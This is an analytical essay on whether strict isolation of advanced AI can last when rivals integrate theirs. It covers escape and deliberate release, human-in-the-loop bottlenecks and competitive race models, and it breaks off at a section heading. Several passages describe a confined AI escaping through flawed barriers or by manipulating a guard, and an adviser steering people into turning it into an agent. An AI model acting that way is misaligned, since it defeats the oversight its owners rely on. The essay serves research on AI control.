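# Whether strict isolation of advanced AI systems can last when rivals integrate theirs

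## What isolation and integration mean for an AI system

An organisation can isolate an AI model by installing it on a computer with no network connection, where an employee types in a question, reads the answer and decides what to do. Or it can integrate the same model by connecting it to the organisation's code, mail and payment systems. The model can then read a customer's complaint, find and fix the fault in the software, reply to the customer and issue a refund, perhaps before any employee knows about the complaint.

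Strict isolation means keeping an AI system without network access, tools or control of equipment, so that it affects the world only through answers people read. Integration means giving a system live data, tools and authority to act inside an organisation's work. Researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI have long proposed isolation (called "confinement" or "boxing" in older papers) as a way to get useful work from a system nobody fully trusts. The main objection is that an isolated adviser is slower and less useful than an integrated system, so competing firms and states will sooner or later integrate theirs, even if the isolation is secure.

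### Five steps from isolation to integration

Most real arrangements fall between a disconnected machine and a fully connected one. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, describes a hierarchy of security levels that Yampolskiy had proposed earlier, running from unrestricted communication with a system to none. The hierarchy covers only communication, but current systems also run code and operate other software, so a scale for them has to cover those actions too.

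| Step | Who acts | What flows in | What can flow out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected adviser | People carry out every action | Whatever people type or load by hand | Answers that people read |
| Adviser with read-only data | People carry out every action | Live records, documents or web pages | Answers, plus the queries that fetch the data |
| Agent confined to a sandbox | The system, inside a closed computing environment | Files and tools that people put there | Results that people copy out |
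| Agent that needs approval for each action | The system, once a person agrees | Live data and the results of earlier actions | Approved actions, such as a message, a changed file or a payment |
| Agent that acts under supervision | The system, without waiting | Live data and the results of earlier actions | Any action its permissions allow, until a person intervenes |

An adviser is an AI system that only answers questions or makes recommendations, while people carry out every action. Researchers also call this an "oracle" or "tool AI". An agent is an AI system that takes actions in sequence towards a goal, with or without approval of each step. A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a system can act without reaching outside systems.

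At a firm that pays many invoices, a clerk using a disconnected adviser pastes in the text of an invoice and asks whether anything looks wrong. Given read-only data, the adviser can look up the matching purchase order itself. A sandboxed agent could write a program that matches thousands of invoices to orders and test it on copies of the records, and the firm would then decide whether to use the program. An agent that needs approval prepares each payment and waits for the clerk to agree. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action before it happens. A supervised agent pays without waiting for approval, while the clerk watches a screen and can halt the run. The clerk is then a human on the loop, someone who watches a system act by itself and can intervene.

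A clerk who takes advice from an AI and a clerk who approves an AI agent's payments can both stop a payment. The first has to make the payment herself, while the second only has to approve it, which takes less effort and probably less thought. But using an adviser doesn't guarantee that the clerk will think about each payment. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that argues against relying on advisers, that the more people trust such a system, the less they check its answers before acting on them. If a firm's staff follow every recommendation without reading it, their adviser is in practice close to a supervised agent.

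The scale ranks systems by their authority to act, which does not exactly match how dangerous they are. A system with "read-only" access to the web still sends information out, because its search queries contain text. A sandboxed agent with no outside connection may therefore have less contact with the world than an adviser with a search engine. Only the disconnected adviser counts as strict isolation. An organisation that abandons strict isolation has several intermediate levels available before it reaches an agent acting under supervision, and much of the dispute is about whether competition lets anyone stay at those levels.

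The amount that human involvement slows a system also varies a good deal within a single step. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide written for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), compares two extremes, both of which can be described as having "a human in the loop". If a system needs a person's consent once a day and does an enormous number of tasks in between, oversight adds little delay. If a person has to understand every decision about how the system allocates its internal resources, the work could become very slow.

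### Why researchers proposed isolation

The case for isolation starts from doubt about a system's goals. Human values are complicated, and no one has written them down precisely enough for a machine to pursue them safely. Sotala and Yampolskiy review the argument that a very capable system could do great harm without malice, simply because it is indifferent to what people care about. Designers who are unsure of a system's goals can still limit what it can do. A system that cannot send messages, move money or run machines has fewer ways to do damage if its goals turn out to be wrong, and its owners don't need to solve the problem of values before they switch it on.

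An isolated AI system may still be useful. One rule Yampolskiy proposed is to ask it only "safe questions", which a human could in principle answer without the machine. For example, a researcher with two candidate cures for cancer might ask which to pursue first. Yampolskiy reasons that she could have found the better treatment anyway, so the answer affects only how soon she finds it. Under this rule, even a very powerful system would do little more than save time.

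A useful AI system cannot be completely isolated. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, observed that a system must affect people in some way to be useful or interesting to them, and that information leaks out as soon as anyone looks at it. Restricting a system's knowledge also limits its usefulness. A system that did not know humans existed would be less likely to manipulate them, but it could do far fewer kinds of task. The survey reports a rough consensus that outside constraints might provide extra time with less advanced systems but would fail against a truly superintelligent one. Even sympathisers therefore see isolation as a temporary measure, so how long people will maintain it matters as much as how strict it is.

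Much of the vocabulary dates from the early 2010s. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed an Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, and found that even this was hard to control. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had ignored the distinction between a tool and an agent.

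Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program considers possible routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some chosen measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and the alternatives that also scored well, whereas an agent executes the action. Programmers can leave out the execution step if they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought they could do so with most or all modern software. He concluded that people should, by default, picture advanced AI as working like a tool.

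Karnofsky distinguished his tool from a caged oracle, which people usually imagined as a machine with its own goals that humans had trapped in a box. His tool had no goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had an older reply to such suggestions, which *Superintelligence 15* reproduces. He argued that a system needs goals even to decide how to think, because finding a good answer among all possible answers is a demanding search. That disagreement is about how safe an adviser would be. It has less bearing on whether owners would keep one, since both the tool and the oracle give their answers to a person, and the owner has to wait for that person to act on them.

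Bostrom's *Superintelligence* grouped these ideas into four types, which the reading-group guide summarises. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool is a system not built to pursue goals. Oracles correspond to the two kinds of adviser in the table. A genie that describes what it is about to do and waits for consent is close to an agent that needs approval. Sovereigns belong at the supervised end of the scale or beyond it, and the guide points out that even an AI doing an ordinary office job would count as one if it ran itself. Tools are harder to place on the scale, because the label describes how a system works internally rather than what its owners allow it to do.

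Bostrom also noted that each type could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle can supply the blueprint for something that a genie would have built. On this view, all the types can achieve the same things in the long run. But an imitation can be slower than the original, and in a competition that difference in speed may matter most.

### Escape and release

Isolation can fail because the system escapes or because its owners deliberately release it. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Kaj Sotala, 2016) lists these as separate routes to an AI that acts autonomously. To escape, the system can exploit a flaw in the physical or software barriers, or manipulate a person into opening them. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) adds that owners who release a system might also put it in charge of a major corporation.

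Much of the writing on confinement deals with escape, which is a problem for security engineers. Better barriers and tighter monitoring help prevent escape, but they don't stop an owner from releasing a system deliberately. Sotala observes that confinement depends on the assumption that a system's builders want to keep it confined. A cautious group that solved every technical problem of containment would have shown that isolation can work, but it could not control what the next group did with its own system.

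Some cases are hard to classify. If a system manipulates its guard into connecting it to the network, the literature counts that as escape, even though a person made the decision. A firm can also release a system without ever deciding to. It might let its AI adviser read the mail, then draft replies, then send routine ones without approval, and each change looks small to the people making it. These changes may be harder to reverse than to make. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that people could come to rely on a system so heavily that they can no longer reset or modify it.

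Whether isolation can survive competition depends on whether owners choose to let their systems out. Escapes matter here mainly because of how owners respond to them. In 2026, for example, after agents at OpenAI gained access to the internet, AI laboratories had to decide how far to restrict their own systems.

### The claim in four premises

The argument that competition will defeat isolation rests on four premises:

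1. Isolation makes a system less useful to its owner.
2. Integration gives the owner speed and coordination.
3. Rivals will take that advantage.
4. No force is strong enough to stop them.

Sotala and Yampolskiy remark that a system free to act could serve its creators better, which makes it less likely that everyone will adopt outside constraints. The weak form of this claim is that some rivals will integrate their systems, and one or two would be enough to make it true. The strong form is that their success will then lead more cautious developers to integrate too. If most laboratories isolated their systems and a few did not, that would confirm the weak claim and count against the strong one. But the majority's isolation might not make the world any safer if the few had the most capable systems.

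The premises about usefulness and speed concern the isolation cost, which is the speed, quality or revenue that an actor gives up by isolating its system instead of integrating it. Theory gives reasons to expect a cost but little indication of its size. The best evidence of its size comes from experiments that give a model tools in one condition and withhold them in another, or that make it wait for human approval. The size almost certainly depends on the task. A mathematical proof loses little value if it is delivered on paper, while a response to a cyberattack in progress may be worthless if it comes an hour late. Records of how companies use AI help show which kind of task takes up most of the working day, and financial trading shows what happened in a business where speed was very valuable.

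Whether rivals will act on the advantage depends on competitive pressure, which is the loss an actor expects if it keeps a restriction that its rivals drop. Researchers can use formal models to calculate how large that loss must be before a rational actor drops the restriction too, but they have to estimate its actual size from observed behaviour: the autonomy that companies grant their systems, the restrictions that AI laboratories imposed on themselves in 2026 and then kept or loosened, and the record of armed forces, which face harsher competition than most firms.

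The last premise is the most open to challenge, because it denies that any force can stop the shift to agents. Gwern thinks a world of advisers is highly unstable, but allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about correlated failures might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them will always remain. In 2012, Karnofsky responded to people who told him that someone would build an agent to outrace other teams. He answered that such a person would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of shortsighted greed, and that the right remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He did not try to show that nobody would build one. His answer works only if somebody can enforce such measures on every serious competitor. The evidence on whether that is possible comes from agreements and laws, and from older attempts to isolate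 valuable systems, such as the air gap in industrial plants, where operators keep a protected computer system disconnected from outside networks.

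## The argument that an isolated adviser loses to an integrated agent

In their 2015 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted that the owners of an AI adviser would not keep it as only an adviser for long. They reasoned that firms replace workers with machines to save money, work faster and make fewer mistakes. A machine doesn't have to match the worker, because one that does the job almost as well may cost much less than a salary. With an adviser, a person still has to read the answers and act on them. Once the system can do that too, its owner has the same reasons to automate it.

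Sotala and Yampolskiy expected the pressure to give AI systems control to be greatest in fields where the stakes are high, opponents are active and decisions are urgent. Financial trading and missile defence already fitted that description, and they thought corporate management and fraud detection could follow. If a bank's AI adviser flags a suspicious transfer and a clerk reads the warning twenty minutes later, the thief may already have moved the money. If thieves automate their side as well, the bank can hardly keep waiting for the clerk. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this an arms race, in which an owner may have little choice but to hand the AI more and more control.

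When the owner has no competitors to keep up with, as in most historical research, their argument gives no reason to integrate the system beyond the ordinary savings of automation. They still counted both confinement and question-answering systems among the most promising measures for the medium term. They also suggested that someone should develop off-the-shelf confinement software, so that a team that unexpectedly built a powerful system could confine it without a large investment in security. Such software would make isolation cheaper to install, but the owner would still have to wait for a person to act on each answer.

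### Four motives for release

In his 2016 essay, Sotala gave four motives for deliberately releasing a confined system: profit or competition, moral conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation.

The most familiar motive for integration is profit. A firm could put a capable AI in charge of its business, or replace all its employees with one. The AI would think faster than human managers, take in more information, and pursue a single purpose without office politics. Competitors would then have to follow or lose customers. Sotala thought the risk of an AI ruining the company it runs might hold firms back. Established companies have a lot to lose, so he expected startups to take the risk first, in the hope of displacing them. The caution of today's leading firms is therefore a weak guide to what their industries will do. But a startup that rents its AI from a large laboratory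 can only give it as much freedom as the laboratory's terms allow.

People might also free an AI out of moral conviction, whatever their rivals do. Some philosophers have asked whether machines could have rights, and not everyone accepts that confining an AI is ethical. Sotala imagines a designer who knows that the system cannot suffer but still comes to see it as something like a child that deserves freedom.

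Researchers may be confident that a system is safe because they think it is too weak to do harm, or because they think they have given it human values. When Sotala wrote, AI researchers used no confinement and connected many of their systems directly to the internet, because they reasonably believed that these were nowhere near general intelligence. If researchers are right about a system's safety, releasing it does no damage. But competition can make them confident too early, because a laboratory that is losing customers has a reason to accept weak evidence that its system is safe.

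Sotala draws on James Miller to explain how desperation could lead someone to release an AI. A person close to death or on the losing side of a war might free an AI they knew to be dangerous, since even a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death. Miller calls this rational for anyone who values their own survival above everything else. It could still be terrible for everyone else, because they would share the danger without having needed rescue.

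In 2018 Sotala added criminal and terrorist purposes to the list of reasons for release. An agreement that removed all competitive pressure between laboratories would therefore leave several reasons in place. Most of these are individual motives, however, and a large laboratory can overrule an engineer who wants to release a system out of sympathy for it. Competitive pressure is harder to resist because it affects the whole organisation, including the managers who could otherwise block a release.

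### The human bottleneck

Gwern went further than Sotala and Yampolskiy. He argued that agents are worth more than advisers because they don't have to wait for humans to act, and that they also become more intelligent because a system learns better when it chooses its own data, tools and experiments. If both claims are correct, a firm that keeps an adviser falls behind its rivals in both speed and intelligence.

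The economic argument is that customers accept advice only as a substitute for the result, and will take the result itself when somebody offers it. A driver, for example, would rather arrive without driving than get excellent directions. Gwern then applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps come to take up most of the time. As an AI gets faster, the person who checks its work accounts for a growing share of the delay.

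The following example uses invented numbers. A firm takes 60 minutes to make a certain kind of decision. Its AI spends 30 minutes on analysis, and an employee spends the other 30 reading, checking and acting on the answer. The firm then buys an AI that is ten times faster.

| Arrangement | AI's time | Employee's time | Whole cycle | Speed compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adviser | 30 min | 30 min | 60 min | 1 |
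| Adviser ten times faster | 3 min | 30 min | 33 min | 1.8 |
| Adviser that answers instantly | 0 min | 30 min | 30 min | 2 |
| Agent ten times faster, no employee | 3 min | 0 min | 3 min | 20 |

With the employee in place, no improvement to the AI can more than double the firm's speed. Removing the employee makes the firm twenty times faster than it was originally and eleven times faster than a competitor that uses the same AI as an adviser.

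The employee presumably catches some mistakes, however. Let *V* be the value of one completed decision, and let *L* be the average loss per decision from mistakes that the employee would have caught. The adviser produces *V* every 33 minutes, while the agent produces *V* − *L* every 3 minutes. The agent earns more per minute as long as

(*V* − *L*) / 3 > *V* / 33, which means *L* < (10/11) *V*, or about 0.91 *V*.

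Integration is better than isolation until the expected loss per decision exceeds about 0.91 of the decision's value. An integrated firm can lose most of each decision's value and still do better than an isolated one because it makes so many more decisions.

The limit also rises as the AI gets faster. With the original slow AI, an agent would take 30 minutes and the adviser 60, so integration would stop being worthwhile once mistakes wiped out half the value of a decision. With an AI a hundred times faster, the limit is about 99%. This fits Gwern's remark that an owner may replace a person with an AI that is worse in many respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper.

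But an average can hide a rare disaster. If the agent makes one serious mistake in every thousand decisions, which take it 50 hours of running, the firm would prefer the adviser only if that mistake cost more than about 909 decisions are worth. A misdirected payment will seldom cost that much, but the loss of a customer database might. The calculation doesn't apply to a mistake that bankrupts the firm, because there would be no later decisions to make up for it. The firm also counts only its own losses, so it ignores harm to outsiders unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

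The example also depends on the firm always having another decision worth making. Suppose only ten come up in a working day. The adviser and the employee handle all ten in five and a half hours, while the agent takes half an hour. Unless customers pay for faster answers, the firm gains only the employee's time, and integration stops paying once mistakes cost more than half an hour's wages per decision. For most decisions of any importance, that limit is far lower than 0.91 of their value.

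A busy firm could also hire more people. If the decisions don't depend on one another, ten employees checking answers in parallel can keep up with an AI that produces one every three minutes. Each decision still takes 33 minutes, but the firm completes as many per day as the agent would. Its only added expense is salaries. This doesn't work when each step depends on the result of the one before. If an engineer is trying one repair after another until a machine starts, extra engineers can't check the fifth repair before somebody has tried the fourth. The bottleneck argument is therefore much stronger for long chains of dependent steps, and for contests in which an opponent moves while the employee is reading, than for unrelated cases.

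### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's claim about intelligence is less obvious. He argues that choosing actions can improve a system's answers, even if answers are all that anyone wants from it. He contrasts an adviser that learns only by supervised or unsupervised learning, which studies a fixed collection of data and gives its best guess, with systems that use reinforcement learning, which try actions, receive rewards and adjust their behaviour. The actions that he says can help include choosing which parts of a question to concentrate on, how long to think, when to look something up, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next.

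Choosing which data to collect can save a great deal of work in simple cases. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand tests. If the laboratory can choose each temperature after seeing the previous result, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten. Gwern cites a 2010 survey by Burr Settles for the general result that, on a toy problem, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Real problems are rarely this simple, and for experimental design Gwern mentions gains of 50 per cent or more over naive designs, which are valuable but far smaller than the hundredfold saving in the laboratory example.

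Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that no human game contained. Programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to sequences so poor that no competent person plays them, because the records contain no examples. Gwern also mentions YouTube, where engineers switched from a system that predicted the next video to one that used reinforcement learning. The work's lead author called the change the largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

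These are good reasons to train a system by letting it act, but weaker reasons to connect it to the outside world. AlphaGo could play against itself on a closed network. YouTube's system needed constant feedback from viewers, but it only recommended videos, and people decided what to watch. Most of the choices on Gwern's list take place inside the computer, and strict isolation forbids only those that reach outside it. A laboratory could train a model by trial and error in a simulation and then install it on a disconnected machine as an adviser. The owner would give up live databases, web searches and experiments that the system runs by itself. That could be a serious loss, but it is smaller than the loss from never letting the system learn by acting.

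Gwern also offers a short general proof that an agent can always match an adviser. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the strategies available to it include all those available to an adviser. Its best strategy must therefore be at least as good as the adviser's, and it can perform better where actions help.

The logic is sound, but it compares the best possible strategies, and an owner gets whatever strategy training produces. Gwern himself says that the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help, and that where they do help, it must look far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring. The proof also assumes that mistakes along the way do no lasting damage, but an agent could delete a company's accounts before learning not to.

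People isolate a system when they doubt that it has learned when not to act, and isolation removes the dangerous strategies whether or not it has. The proof doesn't account for the value of that protection, so it will persuade only owners who already trust the system. Gwern acknowledges that a reader might accept the proof and still believe that agents and advisers end up equally intelligent. He also grants that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

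### When people stop checking the advice

An owner can also keep a system formally isolated while the people around it do what it recommends. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that people may lack the time, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify an AI's advice. They cite Friedman and Kahn, who warned in 1992 of what could happen with APACHE, a computer program that advised doctors. As the medical profession came to trust the program, doctors might begin to act on its recommendations automatically, and a colleague who disagreed would find it increasingly hard to object. APACHE would then in effect be making clinical decisions, though it had no control over any treatment.

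People can have reason to follow an AI's advice even if they don't trust it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom the survey also cites, observed that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for the outcome. An AI's recommendation would protect them even better. Sotala describes a company whose AI adviser has never been wrong, where no one will risk their job by going against it. Even an employee with serious doubts may go along, because they would have an excuse if the advice turned out to be bad but none if they overruled good advice.

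People who rely on advice can also lose the ability to judge it. Gwern compares them to drivers who follow satellite navigation and no longer know the way. Once people's corrections do more harm than good, as eventually happened when people and computers played chess as partners, the system's owner has little reason to keep them involved. Advice can affect the world simply because people follow it. So many drivers use Google Maps, which Karnofsky took as his model of a safe tool, that its routes change the traffic it predicts. Critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere have accused such programs of making congestion worse.

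Competition can produce the same result without anybody changing the system's permissions. Suppose the employee in the invented example glances at each answer for one minute instead of studying it for thirty. The cycle falls from 33 minutes to 4. The firm gets most of the agent's speed and loses most of the protection, but it can still truthfully report that a person carries out every action. An inspector who counted approvals would find nothing wrong. The inspector would learn more from how long people spend on each decision and how often they reject the advice.

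Isolation still provides some protection when staff follow an adviser's instructions carelessly. A disconnected adviser cannot send ten thousand messages in a minute, because a person has to send them. Someone who usually agrees with the adviser may still balk at an absurd instruction. If the owner discovers a fault, the staff can stop following the advice at once, provided they still know how to do the work without it.

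An adviser might also recommend its own integration. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 analysis of Oracle AI, imagines asking an adviser for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The adviser is itself one of those resources, and may be the most powerful. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the adviser into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan. The change could be a by-product, or the plan could lead people to consult the adviser constantly and always do as it suggests.

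Some readers who replied to Armstrong were not convinced. One argued that a system told to do a limited task and stop has no reason to turn itself into something that keeps going, just as Google Maps doesn't send a driver bound for Tunbridge Wells to Timbuktu. The answer was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits what the system does, but not what the plan contains. Another reader expected future advisers to develop gradually from earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents, and thought it futile to speculate about systems nobody had defined. Armstrong's side claimed only that the argument held in a toy case, and left open how far it applied to real systems.

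When owners face competition, the argument doesn't require the AI to have a hidden motive. A human consultant who studied a slow billing department would probably recommend automating it, and an honest AI adviser might recommend the same for the same reason. But that advice depends on how much the firm would gain from integration. If the department handles only ten bills a day, an honest adviser should recommend leaving it as it is.

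### Replies in defence of the adviser

Karnofsky's case for the adviser rests partly on how useful it could be. In a part of his 2012 essay, reposted by another reader as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he predicted that a general AI working as a tool could be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer than an agent. Its users could inspect its reasoning and test a proposed set of goals before giving them to any agent, so the tool might help to solve the problem that makes agents dangerous. This argument challenges the premise that isolation makes a system significantly less useful. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a bolder version, in which the first team to build such a tool uses it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a general AI, so no rival would get the chance to gain from integrating one.

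Defenders of the competition argument can answer that usefulness is relative. An adviser that doubles a firm's speed is much less valuable if a competitor has an agent that makes it twenty times faster. The bolder version also works only if the team has a very large lead, since a rival that integrates a somewhat weaker system may catch up while the leader's staff are still reading their system's advice.

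Karnofsky responded to the worry that a system must gather data to give good answers, and that gathering data is a kind of action. His tool would treat its data as fixed. Where more would help, it would explain what to collect and why, and people would decide whether to collect it. He added that people could give the tool more autonomy over time, for example by letting it skip a step of human review once experience showed that it worked as intended. One of Armstrong's readers asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small change seemed like a good idea at the time. Karnofsky would presumably answer that each change must pass a test in its own field. That would work if the people in charge were willing to stop when a test failed, but competition makes it difficult for them to stop.

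The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes a different part of the argument. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares a language model to a forklift. Barak is much weaker than a champion weightlifter, but with a forklift he can lift more than she can. That strength belongs to the driver and machine together, and he suggests that intelligence can work the same way. A language model such as GPT gets most of its ability from one task, predicting how a text continues, and it has no goals of its own. A person can use that ability, and so can an AI agent built on top of the model.

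Barak argues that acting cannot be the main source of intelligence, because training on this scale takes trillions of small adjustments and no system could make them all by acting and waiting for a reward. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of computing power went into prediction, and that only a little further training was needed to produce a chatbot or a trading agent. Laboratories have since spent far more on reinforcement learning, so the figure is probably out of date, though prediction from existing data remains the foundation. He thinks tools and agents specialise more than they compete.

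If Barak is right, Gwern's claim about intelligence is much weaker than it looks, and an isolated adviser could be as clever as any agent. But Barak doesn't dispute the economic claim. He says he does not expect tools by themselves to bring the same economic benefits, and he doesn't insist that people always stay in the loop. His picture may even make isolation harder to maintain, because if nearly all the work goes into the predictor, its owner needs little more to turn it into an agent. A reader made this point in reply, citing AutoGPT, a 2023 program that lets a language model pursue a goal through a series of steps, and added that there was competitive pressure to build such programs. Barak himself expects a world with many agents pursuing conflicting objectives to be more likely than one with a single dominant agent, since many agents could share the same predictor. That would probably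 increase the competitive pressure.

Eric Drexler makes an economic case against general agents. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a limited task. Gwern summarises the conclusion as a prediction that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. A firm that wants translations can buy a translation service, which it can test far more thoroughly than a system that runs the whole office. On this view, rivals would gain no great advantage by building one autonomous system that does everything, so the premise that they will build one is much weaker.

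Bostrom had already given a reason to doubt this in 2014, in a passage that Gwern quotes. A modern economy contains so many different tasks that nobody could write special software for all of them, and some would change before the work was finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler's conclusion also falls short of strict isolation, since even a payment service that does only one thing needs access to a bank account. If Drexler is right, firms may end up with many narrow systems that act within tight limits. That would be safer than a single general agent with wide authority, but the systems would still be integrated.

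In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues developed the idea of a system without goals that would try to understand the world but not change it. One part of their proposed "Scientist AI" would produce theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer was. Bengio and his colleagues wanted the system to speed up research and to act as a guardrail that blocks AI agents' proposed actions when they seem too likely to cause harm.

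The proposal challenges the premise that a system without agency must be much less useful. Gwern would reply that a scientist who can choose and run experiments learns faster than one who can only comment on the results. But a Scientist AI could recommend experiments for people to carry out, and Amdahl's law implies that removing those people would save little time when the experiment itself is slow. In the earlier invented example, the AI takes 3 minutes and the employee takes 30. If a laboratory test adds a week, removing the employee would shorten the cycle by about 0.3 per cent, too little for a sensible rival to take a serious risk. If the experiment is instead a computer program that runs in one minute, the employee takes up most of the cycle, and the pressure to remove them returns. An isolated Scientist AI might therefore remain competitive in biology but fall far behind in software.

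The guardrail, by contrast, only has a purpose if somebody is already running agents. It would also have to read their plans and block actions without waiting for a person, so it would be part of an integrated system. It could, however, reduce the delay that caution adds. If an automatic check took one minute per decision, the agent in the example would complete a cycle in four minutes instead of three. A rival that dropped the check would make a third more decisions per hour, whereas a rival that dropped the employee's thirty-minute review would make eleven times as many.

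## Models of rivals choosing how far to isolate

The bottleneck calculation compared one firm's earnings with and without an employee in the loop. It left out that a firm's best choice may depend on what its rival does, and that one firm's accident can hurt another. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can include both.

### A game with two developers

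In an example with invented numbers, two developers share a market worth 100 points, and each must either isolate its AI system or integrate it. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one integrates, it works faster and takes 80, leaving 20 for its rival. But an integrated system might cause an accident that hurts the whole industry, for instance by damaging networks that both developers use. Each developer that integrates therefore imposes an expected loss of *x* points (the size of the damage multiplied by its probability) on both itself and its rival.

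| One developer's result | Rival isolates | Rival integrates |
|---|---|---|
| It isolates | 50 | 20 − *x* |
| It integrates | 80 − *x* | 50 − 2*x* |

If the rival isolates, a developer does better by integrating when 80 − *x* > 50, or *x* < 30. If the rival integrates, the developer does better by integrating when 50 − 2*x* > 20 − *x*, which also gives *x* < 30. So whatever the other does, each developer prefers to integrate when *x* is below 30 and to isolate when it is above 30.

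For any *x* between 0 and 30, both developers integrate and both end up worse off than if they had isolated. Suppose *x* is 20. If both isolate, each gets 50. If only one integrates, it gets 60 and its rival gets 0. The rival then does better by integrating too, which leaves each with 10. Neither will return to isolation on its own, because its result would fall from 10 to 0. This pattern, called a prisoner's dilemma, can arise even if neither developer is greedy or misjudges the danger.

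A penalty of more than 10 points on integrating would restore isolation, because it would outweigh the 10 points a developer gains by integrating. With a penalty of 11, a lone integrator gets 49 instead of the 50 it would get by isolating. A developer whose rival has integrated gets −1 by following and 0 by staying isolated. The penalty can be much smaller than the harm, since each integrated system lowers the two developers' combined score by 40 points.

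The threshold is 30 because a lone integrator takes 30 points from its rival. If it took *D* points, both developers would integrate whenever *x* was below *D*. In this game integration only moves customers from one developer to the other, but real integration probably also creates some value. If each developer that integrated gained an extra 10 points, both would integrate whenever *x* was below 40. When *x* was below 5, both would be better off than if neither had integrated.

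### Racing to the Precipice

There may be more than two developers, and each can choose among many levels of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Isolation would be one of the precautions included in *s*, so a team that integrates its system to work faster lowers its *s*.

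A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, a weak team can gain little by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. They suggest that teams could reach it gradually, with each lowering its precautions a little in response to the others. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If it lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing.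 But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which means *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams take fewer risks. If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the winner accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, it would take full precautions.

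The model's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. For example, with *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams but 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner out of five is seldom weak.

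In some models, teams are safest when they don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut its precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that public information can also reduce risk. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or discover that they are close and drastically reduce safety to win. In this model, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead makes victory very likely, which is hard to know in advance.

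### When better safety raises the risk

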